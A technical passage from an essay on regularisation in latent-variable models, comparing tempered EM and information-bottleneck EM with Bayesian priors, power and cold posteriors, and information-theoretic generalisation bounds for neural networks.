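This is a strong objection to using tempering for these tasks, but a weaker one to the claim that tempering improves held-out log-likelihood. Hofmann's measure scores words that were not used to estimate the document's topic proportions, and in Brants's experiments that score got worse after a few rounds. Brants's measure scores the same words that were used to estimate the proportions, so it can miss overfitting in those proportions. Retrieval and segmentation can also keep working well even as predictions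 of new words get worse. Brants did not run tempered EM, so the study does not test Hofmann's direct comparison on MED.

Elidan and Friedman's mixture with 25 clusters also stops below γ = 1, but their comparison changed the number of clusters too, so Hofmann's MED experiment is cleaner evidence that a penalty in the final model helps. That penalty was entropy, without the λH(T) term, so the gain did not require compression in IB-EM's sense.

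### An experiment to separate softness from compression

One objective covers both methods and lets the experimenter vary their two ingredients separately:

F + aH(T|Y) − bH(T)

Here a sets the preference for uncertain assignments and b the penalty on spreading examples over clusters. The same derivation as for IB-EM gives the update

Q(t|y) ∝ [P(x[y],t) Q(t)^b]^(1/(1+a))

The running example, with current average assignments of 0.9 and 0.1, shows how much the four combinations differ:

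| a | b | Method | Small cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | EM | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | Tempered EM at γ = 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | IB-EM at γ = 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | Penalty on spreading only | 0.20 |

A suitable test would fit a mixture with too many states to a small sample with groups of unequal size, such as a few hundred digits, some much rarer than others. Every method should use the same starting points, the same imaginary counts and enough rounds to converge. The experimenter should use cross-validation to choose the penalty strength separately for each method, because the same γ has different effects in tempered EM and IB-EM, and then compare held-out log-likelihoods over many splits into training and test data.

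An experimenter could check for an optimisation effect by running ordinary EM from each chosen solution until it converged. If the held-out score stayed as high, the penalty had helped only by leading to a better solution at γ = 1. If the score fell, the penalty was needed in the final model. In that case, the softness view predicts that tempered EM would do as well as IB-EM, while the compression view predicts that IB-EM would do better because it also penalises H(T).

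## The Bayesian alternative: priors on the parameters

Tempered EM and IB-EM both regularise a model by changing how it assigns its examples. A third view puts the problem in the parameters. Maximum likelihood picks one set of parameters and treats it as certain, even when a cluster's template rests on only eight images. The Bayesian remedy is an explicit prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood to give the posterior, which shows how plausible each set of parameters is after seeing the data. With θ for all the parameters together,

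P(θ|data) ∝ P(θ) P(data|θ)

The analyst can then keep the single most probable θ, or avoid relying on a single estimate by averaging the predictions of all possible θ, weighted by the posterior.

### Dirichlet priors as imaginary counts

The usual prior for a list of K probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution. In its simplest form it has one setting, a, and its density is proportional to the product of all the θₖ^(a−1). If value k occurs nₖ times in N observations, the likelihood is the product of all the θₖ^(nₖ). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the prior has the same effect as extra observations. The two ways of using the posterior give

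most probable parameters: θₖ = (nₖ + a − 1) / (N + K(a − 1)), for a ≥ 1

averaging: θₖ = (nₖ + a) / (N + Ka)

Suppose a cluster holds eight images, a pixel can take ten grey levels, and one of these levels occurs in none of the eight. Its estimated probability is then:

| Prior setting a | Most probable parameters | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/18, or 0.056 |
| 1.5 | 0.038 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 1/18, or 0.056 | 0.071 |

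At a = 1 the prior is flat, and the most probable parameters are the maximum-likelihood ones. Averaging over the parameters under the same prior instead adds one imaginary count to each level. This correction makes sense because eight images are weak evidence that a level never occurs. A level with a true probability of 5% is missing from eight images about two times in three.

Averaging is this simple only when the clusters are known. When they are hidden, the exact posterior has to cover all 25³²⁰ ways of dividing 320 images among 25 clusters, so analysts approximate it. Variational Bayes fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, while Gibbs sampling draws cluster assignments from it at random.

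The standard prior for parameters that can take any value, such as cluster means or network weights, is a Gaussian. A Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance v subtracts θ²/(2v) from the log-likelihood for each parameter θ. For network weights, this penalty is called weight decay.

### Where a prior and a compression term act

A prior pulls each cluster's parameters towards a centre that the analyst chooses, while compression pulls them towards the average of the training data. Elidan and Friedman (2003) include a prior in the objective by adding log P(θ), divided by the number of examples, to the average log-likelihood. The prior's influence therefore fades as data accumulate, while the compression term keeps the same weight if γ is fixed.

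The earlier example with two groups shows the difference. A Gaussian prior with variance v on half the difference between the group means shrinks its estimate by the factor w = v / (v + 1/(2n)), for n observations per group:

| Observations per group | w with v = 0.09 | w with v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With v = 0.09, the true squared difference, the prior gives the best factor at every sample size. With v = 0.01, it shrinks far too much when the sample is small. With ten observations per group, the error is 0.064, compared with 0.050 for maximum likelihood. But a poor choice of v matters less as the sample grows, unlike a poor choice of a fixed shrinkage factor.

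A prior can give a non-zero probability to a grey level that never occurs at a given pixel in the training set, but compression can't. Compression can replace a zero in one cluster only by using images from other clusters. If no training image has the level at that pixel, every cluster gives it probability zero at every γ, including γ = 0. A single test image with that level there then makes the average held-out log-likelihood minus infinity. Adding one imaginary count per level gives the missing level a probability of 1/18 in a cluster of eight images.

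Such cases are likely in a small sample. If images have 256 pixels and each pixel can take ten levels, there are 2,560 combinations of pixel and level. Suppose that 50 of these each occur in one image in 1,000. The chance that a given combination is absent from 320 training images but present in at least one of 80 test images is about 5.6%. If the 50 are independent, the chance that this happens to at least one is about 94%.

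The centre and strength of the prior matter too. Suppose a background pixel is white in all eight images of a cluster. With one imaginary count per level, the probability of white falls from 1 to 9/18, which adds 0.69 nats to the log loss whenever a new image in the cluster is white there. A tenth of a count per level gives white a probability of 0.9 and adds only 0.11 nats. Another option is to keep the total at ten imaginary counts but divide them in proportion to the levels in the whole training set. If 95% of all the images are white at that pixel, the probability becomes 17.5/18, or 0.97. A prior centred on the pooled data has much of the same effect as compression, but it also needs a few evenly spread counts to cover levels that never occurred at that pixel in the training set.

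### The prior inside the IB-EM experiments

The finite test scores on the 320 digits already suggested that the IB-EM experiments used a prior. The appendix to Elidan and Friedman's 2005 paper includes the prior's imaginary counts in the formulas for the model's parameters, and the algorithm uses these formulas to follow the path from γ = 0. The prior therefore applies along the whole path, and γ = 1 gives the most probable parameters under that prior, not the maximum-likelihood parameters. Comparing γ* with γ = 1 compares a prior plus compression with the same prior alone.

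The prior can also have more influence in models with more clusters. If each state of the hidden variable gets one imaginary count per grey level, an average cluster in the 25-cluster model has about 13 real images and ten imaginary ones. The prior then supplies 44% of the cluster's template, compared with 14% in the five-cluster model. If all the states instead share a fixed number of imaginary images, the proportion is the same for both models. A fair test of compression would therefore tune the strength of the prior separately for each number of clusters, with and without the compression term.

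### A Bayesian score for the number of states

Averaging over parameters can also help to choose the size of a model. The Bayesian score is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the training data before anyone estimates its parameters:

P(data|model) = ∫ P(data|θ) P(θ) dθ

A larger model can reach a higher best likelihood, but it also spreads its prior over many parameter settings that fit badly, which lowers the likelihood averaged over the prior. Suppose two clusters hold ten examples each, and a binary attribute is on in six examples of one cluster and four of the other. The best likelihood is 1.5 times as high with the clusters separate as with them merged. With a flat prior, however, the average likelihood is 1.4 times as high with them merged. If the counts are instead nine and one, the average likelihood is about 320 times as high with them separate.

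Elidan and Friedman used this comparison to add states as γ rose. They started each hidden variable with two states. Before each increase in γ, they compared every pair of states with a merged version and added a spare state once the score favoured keeping every pair apart. In one experiment on the stock-price data, the algorithm also built a tree of hidden variables above the 20 stocks. These were the results per trading day:

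| States per hidden variable | Hidden variables added | Parameters | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 89 | −19.62 | −19.62 |
| 5 | 6 | 304 | −18.87 | −19.04 |
| 10 | 5 | 769 | −18.53 | −18.96 |
| 20 | 5 | 2,340 | −18.43 | −18.98 |
| 6 to 9, chosen by the score | 6 | 526 | −18.65 | −18.94 |

The Bayesian score led to the model with the best test result, which has less than a quarter as many parameters as the 20-state model. It beats that model by only 0.04 nats per day, or about 12 nats over the 303 test days, and the two models also have different numbers of hidden variables. The result is therefore better evidence that the score finds a compact model than that it greatly improves prediction.

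Elidan and Friedman need such a score even though their objective already contains a regulariser, partly because the compression term disappears at γ = 1, where they end the path. Adding a state or a link between variables then never lowers the best training likelihood, so the objective would favour the densest model.

The other reason, which applies at every γ, is that I(T;Y) depends only on the assignments, so it places no direct penalty on the decoder's complexity. For example, letting one pixel depend on its neighbour as well as on the cluster raises its free parameters from 9 to 90 per cluster, but the penalty for a given set of assignments stays the same. *Information Bottleneck for Non Co-Occurrence Data* (Seldin, Slonim and Tishby, 2007) also combines a bottleneck method with a separate control on model complexity. The control is based on minimum description length, which counts the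 bits needed to describe the model as well as the data.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation and tempered topic models

The most direct comparison between a Dirichlet distribution and tempering comes from topic models. Hofmann's model fits separate topic proportions to every document. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) instead draws each document's proportions from one Dirichlet distribution, then draws a topic for each word from those proportions and a word from that topic. It scores a new document by averaging over all the proportions the document might have.

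This removes many parameters. In their 2003 journal paper, Blei, Ng and Jordan used 16,333 newswire articles with a vocabulary of 23,075 words and held out a tenth of the articles for testing. With 100 topics, Hofmann's model has about 1.5 million topic proportions to fit, which LDA replaces with 100 Dirichlet parameters.

They first showed how badly two older models overfit without correction. One was Hofmann's, and the other was a mixture that assigns each document to a single topic, as the digit mixture assigns each image to one cluster. The table gives test perplexities, where lower is better.

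| Topics | One topic per document | Hofmann's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,266 | 7,052 |
| 10 | 1.93 × 10¹⁷ | 63,800 |
| 100 | 2.39 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 1.72 × 10⁷ |
| 200 | 3.51 × 10²⁶⁴ | 1.31 × 10⁷ |

Guessing uniformly among all the words would give a perplexity of about 23,000, so most of these results are far worse than guessing. In the single-topic mixture, EM assigned each training document to a single topic with near certainty. A new document usually contained a word that was nearly absent from the topic that fit it best. Blei and colleagues corrected this without compression, by placing a Dirichlet prior on each topic's word probabilities. Compression is meant to solve a similar problem in the digit mixture.

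Hofmann's model failed partly because Blei, Ng and Jordan scored it by requiring each new document to have the same topic proportions as some training document. In their main comparison they instead refitted the proportions to each test document, which they note gave Hofmann's model an unfair advantage. LDA still had the lowest perplexity on newswire articles and scientific abstracts. It also did best at predicting a film that a user liked from the user's other choices.

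That comparison does not mention tempering, but Blei, Ng and Jordan had earlier trained Hofmann's model with and without it for the first, shorter version of *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, presented in 2001. They used 2,500 news articles and 1,400 technical abstracts, and reported the results only as curves. Without tempering, the perplexities for more than ten topics were too high to fit on the graph. With tempering, the model beat the single-topic mixture but not LDA, even though they tuned the tempering on part of the test set.

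LDA therefore predicted better than a tempered model, but the two models differ in more than their regulariser. Blei and colleagues regard the Dirichlet distribution in LDA as part of the model rather than a prior on parameters, because it describes how topic proportions vary between documents. LDA's advantage could come from describing this variation better as well as from overfitting less.

The strength of the smoothing can also matter more than the method of fitting. *On Smoothing and Inference for Topic Models* (Asuncion, Welling and colleagues, 2012, first presented in 2009) compared several ways of fitting LDA and found that their updates were nearly the same apart from a constant. Relative to Gibbs sampling, the method that finds the most probable parameters subtracts one from each count, and variational Bayes subtracts about a half. The same prior setting therefore smooths by a different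 amount in each method.

Variational Bayes did much worse than the other methods when both prior settings were 0.1. The differences largely disappeared when Asuncion and colleagues chose the settings for each method on separate validation documents. Even the method that keeps only the most probable parameters became competitive. Much of the apparent benefit of better Bayesian approximations therefore came from the amount of smoothing. Averaging still helped on one collection, where combining ten samples from separate Gibbs runs clearly improved on a single sample.

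Priors, like γ, need held-out data for tuning. Asuncion and colleagues also let the algorithms learn the prior settings from the training data. With these learned settings, one algorithm's test perplexity on a collection of conference papers rose when the number of topics increased from 80 to 160. Resetting the prior on words to 0.13, the value learned with 80 topics, lowered perplexity to 1,464, the same as Gibbs sampling. They describe Hofmann's tempering but do not test it, so their study does not show whether a well-tuned prior would make tempering unnecessary.

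### Raising the likelihood to a power

The Bayesian approach has its own version of tempering. A power posterior raises the likelihood to a power κ and leaves the prior alone:

P(θ|data) ∝ P(θ) P(data|θ)^κ

With a Dirichlet prior, raising the likelihood to the power κ multiplies every real count by κ. If the prior adds one imaginary count for each of ten levels, κ = 0.5 makes eight images count as four, and the probability of an unseen level rises from 1/18 to 1/14. Unlike γ, which acts on the assignments, κ acts on the parameters.

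If the model and the prior are right, ordinary Bayesian updating (κ = 1) gives the best predictions on average. A lower κ can help when the model is wrong. Suppose a file contains each of the eight images twice and the model treats all 16 as independent. The probability of an unseen level falls from 1/18 to 1/26, although the copies add no evidence. Setting κ = 0.5 cancels the double counting and restores the probability to 1/18.

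Grünwald's SafeBayes method, introduced in *The Safe Bayesian*, addresses a less obvious failure. If no distribution in the model is correct, a blend of several poor ones may predict better than the best single one, so the ordinary posterior can stay spread over the poor ones even with a lot of data. A small enough κ can make it concentrate on the best one. To choose κ, SafeBayes predicts each example from those before it. It scores each parameter drawn from the power posterior separately, since averaging their predictions would hide the problem, and keeps the κ with the lowest total loss. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) also deals with choosing the power from data.

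*Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that changing the power does not affect predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample.

### A bottleneck between data and parameters

Alemi and colleagues derived the β-weighted bound from compression, and Alemi later derived power posteriors from an information bottleneck. This bottleneck applies to the parameters, as in Ngampruetikorn and Schwab's regression problem. The parameters should help predict future data while containing little information about the training set.

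That information, I(θ;data), is hard to compute because it involves the average posterior over all the training sets that the source could produce. But it is never larger than the average divergence between the posterior and any fixed distribution P(θ). If we use this upper bound as the penalty and measure fit on the training data, the distribution Q(θ|data) should maximise

E[log P(data|θ)] − (1/κ) D(Q(θ|data) || P(θ))

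The solution is the power posterior, Q(θ|data) ∝ P(θ) P(data|θ)^κ, which reduces to Bayes' theorem at κ = 1. The objective has the same form as the β-weighted bound, with κ in place of γ.

The derivation also shows why the Bayesian approach needs an explicit prior while IB-EM does not. IB-EM can average the assignments of its M training examples and use the result, Q(T), as the reference distribution. For the parameters there is only one training set, and therefore only one posterior, so there is nothing to average. The analyst has to supply the reference distribution, which is the prior.

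### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Experiments on neural networks have often favoured the opposite adjustment. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, review this effect, which Wenzel and colleagues described in 2020. The networks often predict better with a "cold" posterior,

P(θ|data) ∝ [P(data|θ) P(θ)]^(1/τ)

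where the temperature τ is below 1. At τ = 0.1, for instance, both the likelihood and the prior are raised to the tenth power. As τ approaches zero, the posterior shrinks to the most probable parameters, so a cold posterior averages over a narrower range of networks. This is awkward for the view that overfitting comes from too much trust in a single estimate.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations:

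- The likelihood may be wrong. People who build image collections filter and clean them, so the labels may be less noisy than the model assumes. Training on altered copies of the images also changes what the likelihood means. Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the effect in their experiments to such copies, but Nabarro and colleagues found that it could persist even when they handled the copies in a properly Bayesian way.
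- The prior may be wrong. A simple Gaussian prior on the weights can imply strange beliefs about the functions that a network computes. Fortuin and colleagues found that priors better suited to the network changed the strength of the effect.
- The approximation may be wrong. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, and each approximation has its own errors.

Cheng and colleagues compared the second and third explanations. They trained networks on three standard image collections with four families of priors and several approximations, varying τ from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They did not train on altered copies of the images. The results depended heavily on the approximation and little on the family of priors. Mean-field methods, which treat all the weights as independent, showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. Results for the Laplace method, another common approximation, varied.

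*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two weights, each with a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9. The errors mostly cancel, so the variance of the sum is 0.2. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19, which is too small, but it ignores the correlation, so the variance of the sum is 0.38, which is too large. A temperature of 0.53 multiplies both variances by 0.53, which brings the variance of the sum back to 0.2. In the paper's examples, the best temperature was much lower for the model with 1,024 weights than for the one with 2.

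In this case, cooling corrects the approximation, so it is not evidence that the exact posterior is too broad. The paper recommends scaling only the likelihood if the model itself is wrong. It prefers a cold posterior for correcting the mean-field error, which in the Gaussian case leaves the average parameters unchanged.

In *Priors Matter*, colder posteriors also did better outside image classification, when Bayesian networks learned to play simple games by trial and error and had little data at first. Whether to raise or lower the power therefore depends on the faults in the model and the approximation as well as on the amount of data. Cooling acts on the parameters, so these findings do not contradict the choice of γ below 1 in IB-EM, but a general appeal to Bayesian caution cannot justify that choice either.

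Averaging can still help modern networks. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested networks trained in advance to predict from small tables of data. An ensemble that averaged several independently trained networks predicted better than the average single network at every model size and table size tested. With tables of 1,000 rows, the ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next larger size.

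## The objection that compression does not guarantee generalisation

The compression term I(T;Y) does not penalise the decoder, which critics see as its basic flaw as a regulariser. The decoder can memorise every training example even when the hidden variable carries no information about instance identity.

### A fully compressed model that memorises its training set

Take a model with a single cluster. Every example belongs to it, so I(T;Y) is zero. Now let the decoder be flexible enough to place a narrow Gaussian peak of width s on each of the M training examples:

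P(x|t) = (1/M) Σₘ N(x; x[m], s²)

Suppose each example is one number from a Gaussian with variance 1, and M is 100. The true distribution scores −1.42 nats per example on average. With s = 0.001, every training example scores at least 1.4 nats, but a new example at a typical distance of 0.01 from the nearest training example scores about −49. With s = 0.0001, the two scores are 3.7 and about −5,000. The training score increases without limit as s shrinks, while the compression term stays at zero.

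The same thing can happen with binary images. The 600-cluster model in the first section was a list of its training images, with I(T;Y) at 9.2 bits, or 6.4 nats. A single cluster whose decoder gives each of those images a probability of 1/600 defines the same distribution, so it also gives new images a probability of zero, but its I(T;Y) is zero. With free cluster weights, the quantity to maximise was E[log P(X|T)] − (1/γ) I(T;Y). The 600-cluster model scores −6.4/γ, and the single-cluster model scores −6.4 at every γ. They tie at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.5 the single cluster leads by 6.4 nats. Lowering γ therefore doesn't discourage memorising if the decoder can memorise the images.

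A decoder with independent pixels cannot store a list of images. With one cluster, its only template is the average of the training set, though it can still overfit a little. For images with 256 pixels and ten grey levels, the template has 2,304 free probabilities. With 320 training images, the rough rule of parameters divided by examples gives a generalisation gap of about 7 nats, which no value of γ reduces. The penalty works only when the decoder for each state has few parameters for the amount of data and cannot store individual examples.

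### The dispute over compression in neural networks

Most of the debate about compression concerns neural networks that predict a label from an input. Here the code is the set of activations in a hidden layer. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information the code held about the input and about the label during training. They reported that both rose at first, in a fitting phase, and that the information about the input then fell while the information about the label stayed high. They argued that this compression phase helps explain why deep networks generalise.

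Saxe and colleagues challenged the claim in 2018. Their main result, according to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), was that networks with tanh units compressed but networks with ReLU units did not. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, while ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and has no upper limit. The ReLU networks still generalised well.

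The method of measurement explains much of the difference. Researchers usually sorted activations into bins and computed the information from the bin counts. If a tanh unit's activations are spread evenly across ten equal bins, the measured information is 3.3 bits. As the unit's weights grow, its activations crowd into the two end bins, and the measured information drops to about 1 bit even if the exact activations still differ for every input. Goldfeld and colleagues proved in 2019 that for a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function, the true information is constant if the inputs are discrete and infinite if they are continuous. The 2017 experiments used 4,096 distinct inputs. If these are equally likely and no two produce exactly the same activations, the activations carry 12 bits about the input throughout training.

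The falling curves therefore mostly showed activations clustering together, which researchers now call geometric compression. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) uses large-scale estimates to study how this clustering relates to information.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by training networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1, which keeps the information finite. They also worked out that 10,000 samples are enough to measure only about ten binary units reliably, because a wider layer gives almost every sample its own pattern and the estimate just approaches the logarithm of the sample size. Many earlier studies exceeded this limit.

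They trained 375 networks on four data sets. In a large majority of the experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. One network for handwritten digits finished only slightly above 3.3 bits, which is about one pattern per digit. In the runs they plotted, the peak came in the first round, without the initial rise described in the 2017 account. Networks with more compressed codes were not consistently more accurate on new data. The relationship depended on the task, the network and the strength of weight decay. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature, which includes networks that generalise well without clear compression and networks that compress but generalise badly.

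Westphal and colleagues tried to defend the theory by changing the measure of complexity. For each input feature, they add the information it gives about the network's correct outputs to the information all the other features together give, and they average this sum over the features. A function scores low if it needs its features jointly. For example, the complexity is 0 bits if the output is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, because neither bit alone is informative, but 1 bit if the output copies one of them. With this measure, they found compression phases for five activation functions, including ReLU, and in larger networks for images and text.

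This does not revive the 2017 explanation, because the new quantity does not measure what a hidden layer retains about its input. A low value also does not guarantee generalisation. Suppose the inputs are long strings of random bits and the labels are also random. Knowing all the bits but one determines the label about half the time, so a network that has memorised these labels has a complexity of about 0.5 bits, less than a network that copies one bit. Westphal and colleagues report a correlation of −0.79 between generalisation gap and joint processing in image networks of eight depths, but they measured how the networks combined images with random crops and flips, which is a different quantity.

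### An encoder that memorises the labels

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give a simple example of why compression does not guarantee generalisation when the encoder learns from the same data. A learner has to separate two equally common classes. The encoder stores the whole training set and gives each training input the code 0 or 1 according to its label. Every other input gets an arbitrary code, say 0.

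On the training data, the code of an encoder that memorises carries 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, as does the code of a perfect classifier. An objective computed from these two numbers therefore has the same value for both encoders, even though the one that memorises gets half of all new inputs wrong.

The example also refutes a bound that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019. For n training examples, it limits the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on new data and the training error, to

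√[(2^I(input;code) + log(2/δ)) / (2n)]

with probability at least 1−δ. With 1 bit of information, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.7 percentage points. The actual gap is 50 points. The attempted proof had treated the encoder as fixed before training.

This particular counterexample does not apply to IB-EM. IB-EM also fits a table of cluster assignments for the training examples, but it then discards the table and scores a new image using only the cluster weights and the decoder. Anything a mixture model has memorised must therefore be in the decoder, as in the single-cluster example.

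### Adding the encoder's dependence on the training set

Kawaguchi and colleagues answered the counterexample with the bound in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*. For any hidden layer, with probability at least 1−δ,

gap ≤ G₃ √{[(I(input;code|label) + I(encoder;training set)) ln 2 + G₂] / n} + G₁/√n

Both information terms are in bits. Apart from logarithmic factors, G₂ and G₃ stay constant as n grows, and G₁ grows at most with the square root of I(encoder;training set) + 1. The bound holds for every layer, so one can use the layer that gives the lowest value.

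I(input;code|label) is the information the code keeps about the input beyond its label. It can fall to zero without loss of accuracy, unlike I(input;code), which must include the information about the label. For the encoder that memorises, I(input;code|label) is zero, but I(encoder;training set) is at least one bit per training example. Dividing by n therefore leaves at least ln 2 under the square root however large the sample is, so the bound correctly gives no assurance of generalisation.

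If the encoder comes from other data, as when a network reuses layers trained on a public image collection, I(encoder;training set) is zero. Compression then gives a valid guarantee on its own. This guarantee is much better than the conjecture, because 10 bits of extra information add about 7 to the numerator instead of 1,024. Usually there is a trade-off between layers, because deeper codes keep less of the input but take more trained weights to compute, and those weights can depend more on the training set.

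Kawaguchi and colleagues then checked whether these quantities predict the gap. They first trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes while holding an estimate of I(input;code) roughly constant. The correlation with the gap was 0.37 for a different estimate of I(input;code) and 0.41 for the combined measure, so adding the encoder term gained little here. The number of parameters had almost no correlation with the gap.

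It was larger for 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows correlations with the gap in loss, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the input, averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Information about the input, lowest layer | 0.72 | 0.71 |
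| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| I(input;code\|label) + I(encoder;training set), lowest layer | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The combined measure ranked the networks best, although the average information about the input did almost as well. These networks are deterministic, so the researchers had to add noise to the activations to get finite estimates. The estimates therefore depend partly on how far apart the activations lie, as the earlier binned estimates did.

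### Guarantees from description length

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, object that such bounds are vacuous in realistic settings, meaning that they allow any error. They also object to mutual information because relabelling or rearranging the codes does not change it, so it does not measure how simple the encoder is.

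Their alternative measures how many bits it takes to describe the codes of the n training examples together with those of n unseen test examples. The description uses a reference distribution that may depend on the labels but must treat all examples with the same label alike, so it cannot use differences between training and test examples. The description length, MDL, is the average divergence of the actual codes from this reference distribution.

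For a perfect classifier, every code equals its label, so the reference distribution can predict all the codes and MDL is zero. For an encoder that memorises the training set, about n/2 of the inputs with label 1 are training examples with code 1, and about n/2 are test examples with code 0. The reference distribution does not depend on which set an input came from, so it has to spread its probability over all the ways of choosing half of these n examples. MDL is then about n bits, and the bound does not guarantee generalisation.

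With K classes, the average gap is at most a constant times

√[(2·MDL + K + 2) / n]

whatever decoder follows the encoder. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, improved this to roughly MDL/n when the training error is zero and the sample is large. If MDL/n is 0.01, the limit falls from about 14 percentage points (taking the constant as 1) to about one.

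The approach also works for deterministic encoders with continuous codes. One rounds each code to the nearest of a limited set of representatives, then adds the resulting change in the generalisation gap to the bound. Codes that form tight clusters need few representatives, so the theory can explain why clustering might accompany good generalisation even when I(input;code) is infinite.

Turning the bound into a training penalty weakens it. No test examples are available during training, so Sefidgaran and colleagues compute the penalty from the training codes alone, comparing them with a mixture of Gaussians for each class. The encoder that memorises produces perfectly predictable training codes, so it would receive almost no penalty. The penalty therefore cannot rule out memorising, and any improvement from it must come from its effect on ordinary encoders.

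### Prequential regret

The term for the encoder's dependence on the training set is hard to estimate, because a network can have millions of weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, first related it to description length. Write X^m for the m training inputs and Z^m for their codes. The chain rule gives two expressions for the information that the codes and the encoder together carry about the inputs:

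I(X^m;Z^m) + I(X^m;encoder|Z^m) = I(X^m;encoder) + I(X^m;Z^m|encoder)

Information is never negative, so

I(X^m;Z^m) ≤ I(X^m;Z^m|encoder) + I(X^m;encoder)

I(X^m;Z^m|encoder) is the information the codes carry about the training inputs once the encoder is known, and the original bottleneck compresses this quantity. I(X^m;encoder) measures how much the encoder varies with the training inputs, and it cannot exceed the average number of bits needed to write down the weights. Listing a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits, which is far too many to give a useful limit with 50,000 images. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a measure of the weights' complexity that does not require listing them.

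They used the prequential code, which sends the training labels in blocks. The sender and receiver both start with the inputs and the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first block by treating all classes as equally likely, trains the network on it, uses the network's predictions to encode the next block, trains on both blocks, and so on. The receiver can repeat every training step, so it ends up with the final network without being sent any weights. The prequential regret is the total code length of the labels minus their code length under the final network.

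Suppose there are 1,000 labels in ten classes, and the final network fits them at a cost of 0.02 bits each. The costs per label might be:

| Block | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Next 100 | 2.0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Next 200 | 1.0 bit | 3.32 bits |
| Last 600 | 0.5 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Total cost | 1,032 bits | 3,322 bits |
| Regret | 1,012 bits | 3,302 bits |

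Both networks fit their training labels equally well, but the one that had to memorise random labels has more than three times the regret.

Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, relative to the distribution of weights that the training method produces. The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as much probability as one could assign them by working backwards from the weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for a large network. It fails if the network underfits, and it can also fail under strong memorisation, when the weights almost determine the labels.

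They also derive a bound on the number of errors among n test examples, but for deterministic training it is always vacuous. The proof must encode which of the m + n examples formed the training set, so it divides the permitted failure probability by the number of ways to choose them. The bound then allows any number of test errors that a random split could produce with at least the resulting probability, which includes errors on every test example.

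The evidence for the regret is therefore mainly empirical. On 540 CIFAR-10 networks, with 40 blocks of increasing size, its linear correlation with the gap was 0.92 for both loss and classification error. The best combined measure from Kawaguchi and colleagues reached 0.85 for loss and 0.76 for classification error on a matching set of networks. On 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the regret's correlation with the gap again exceeded 0.9. Three of those networks underfitted so badly that their regret was negative.

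We should expect these correlations whether or not compression causes generalisation, because the regret and the generalisation gap are similar quantities. The network predicts every block after the first before training on it, so each of these blocks serves as held-out data. The regret per example is the average loss on unseen labels during training minus the final training loss. The generalisation gap is the final network's loss on unseen labels minus the same final training loss. The regret is still useful when there is no separate test set, but it requires training the network in stages.

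### Information that the decoder can use

Mutual information also doesn't measure how easily a classifier can use a code. Suppose a code takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, with labels A, B, B and A. The code determines the label, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But a logistic classifier's predicted probability of A can only rise or only fall as the code increases, so its log loss can be no lower than that of guessing. If the labels are A, A, B and B instead, the mutual information is the same, but the classifier can be almost perfect.

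Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, published in 2020, measure information relative to a chosen family V of predictors:

I_V(code→label) = H(label) − lowest expected loss of any predictor in V

For the logistic classifier, this quantity is 0 bits with the labels A, B, B, A and 1 bit with A, A, B, B. It equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor.

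Dubois and colleagues define compression in the same way. They give all the inputs of one class, such as cats, arbitrary new labels and measure how well a predictor in V can learn those labels from the code. If it can never do better than guessing, it cannot tell one cat from another, so it cannot treat training cats differently from new ones. They prove that if a code has this property and also retains as much usable information about the real label as possible, every predictor in V that best fits the training data also achieves the lowest possible expected loss on new data. The theorem assumes that the input determines the label.

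To apply the idea, they attach a few extra classifiers to the encoder, train these to learn arbitrary labels within each class, and train the encoder to make them fail. A weight β sets the strength of this penalty. To test it on CIFAR-10, they looked for a classifier that fitted the training data but did as badly as possible on the test data. As β rose, the gap between training and test performance shrank steadily. Test performance improved at first, but fell beyond β = 10 because the encoder lost too much information about the real labels. The best β was again intermediate, although the penalty is not I(T;Y).

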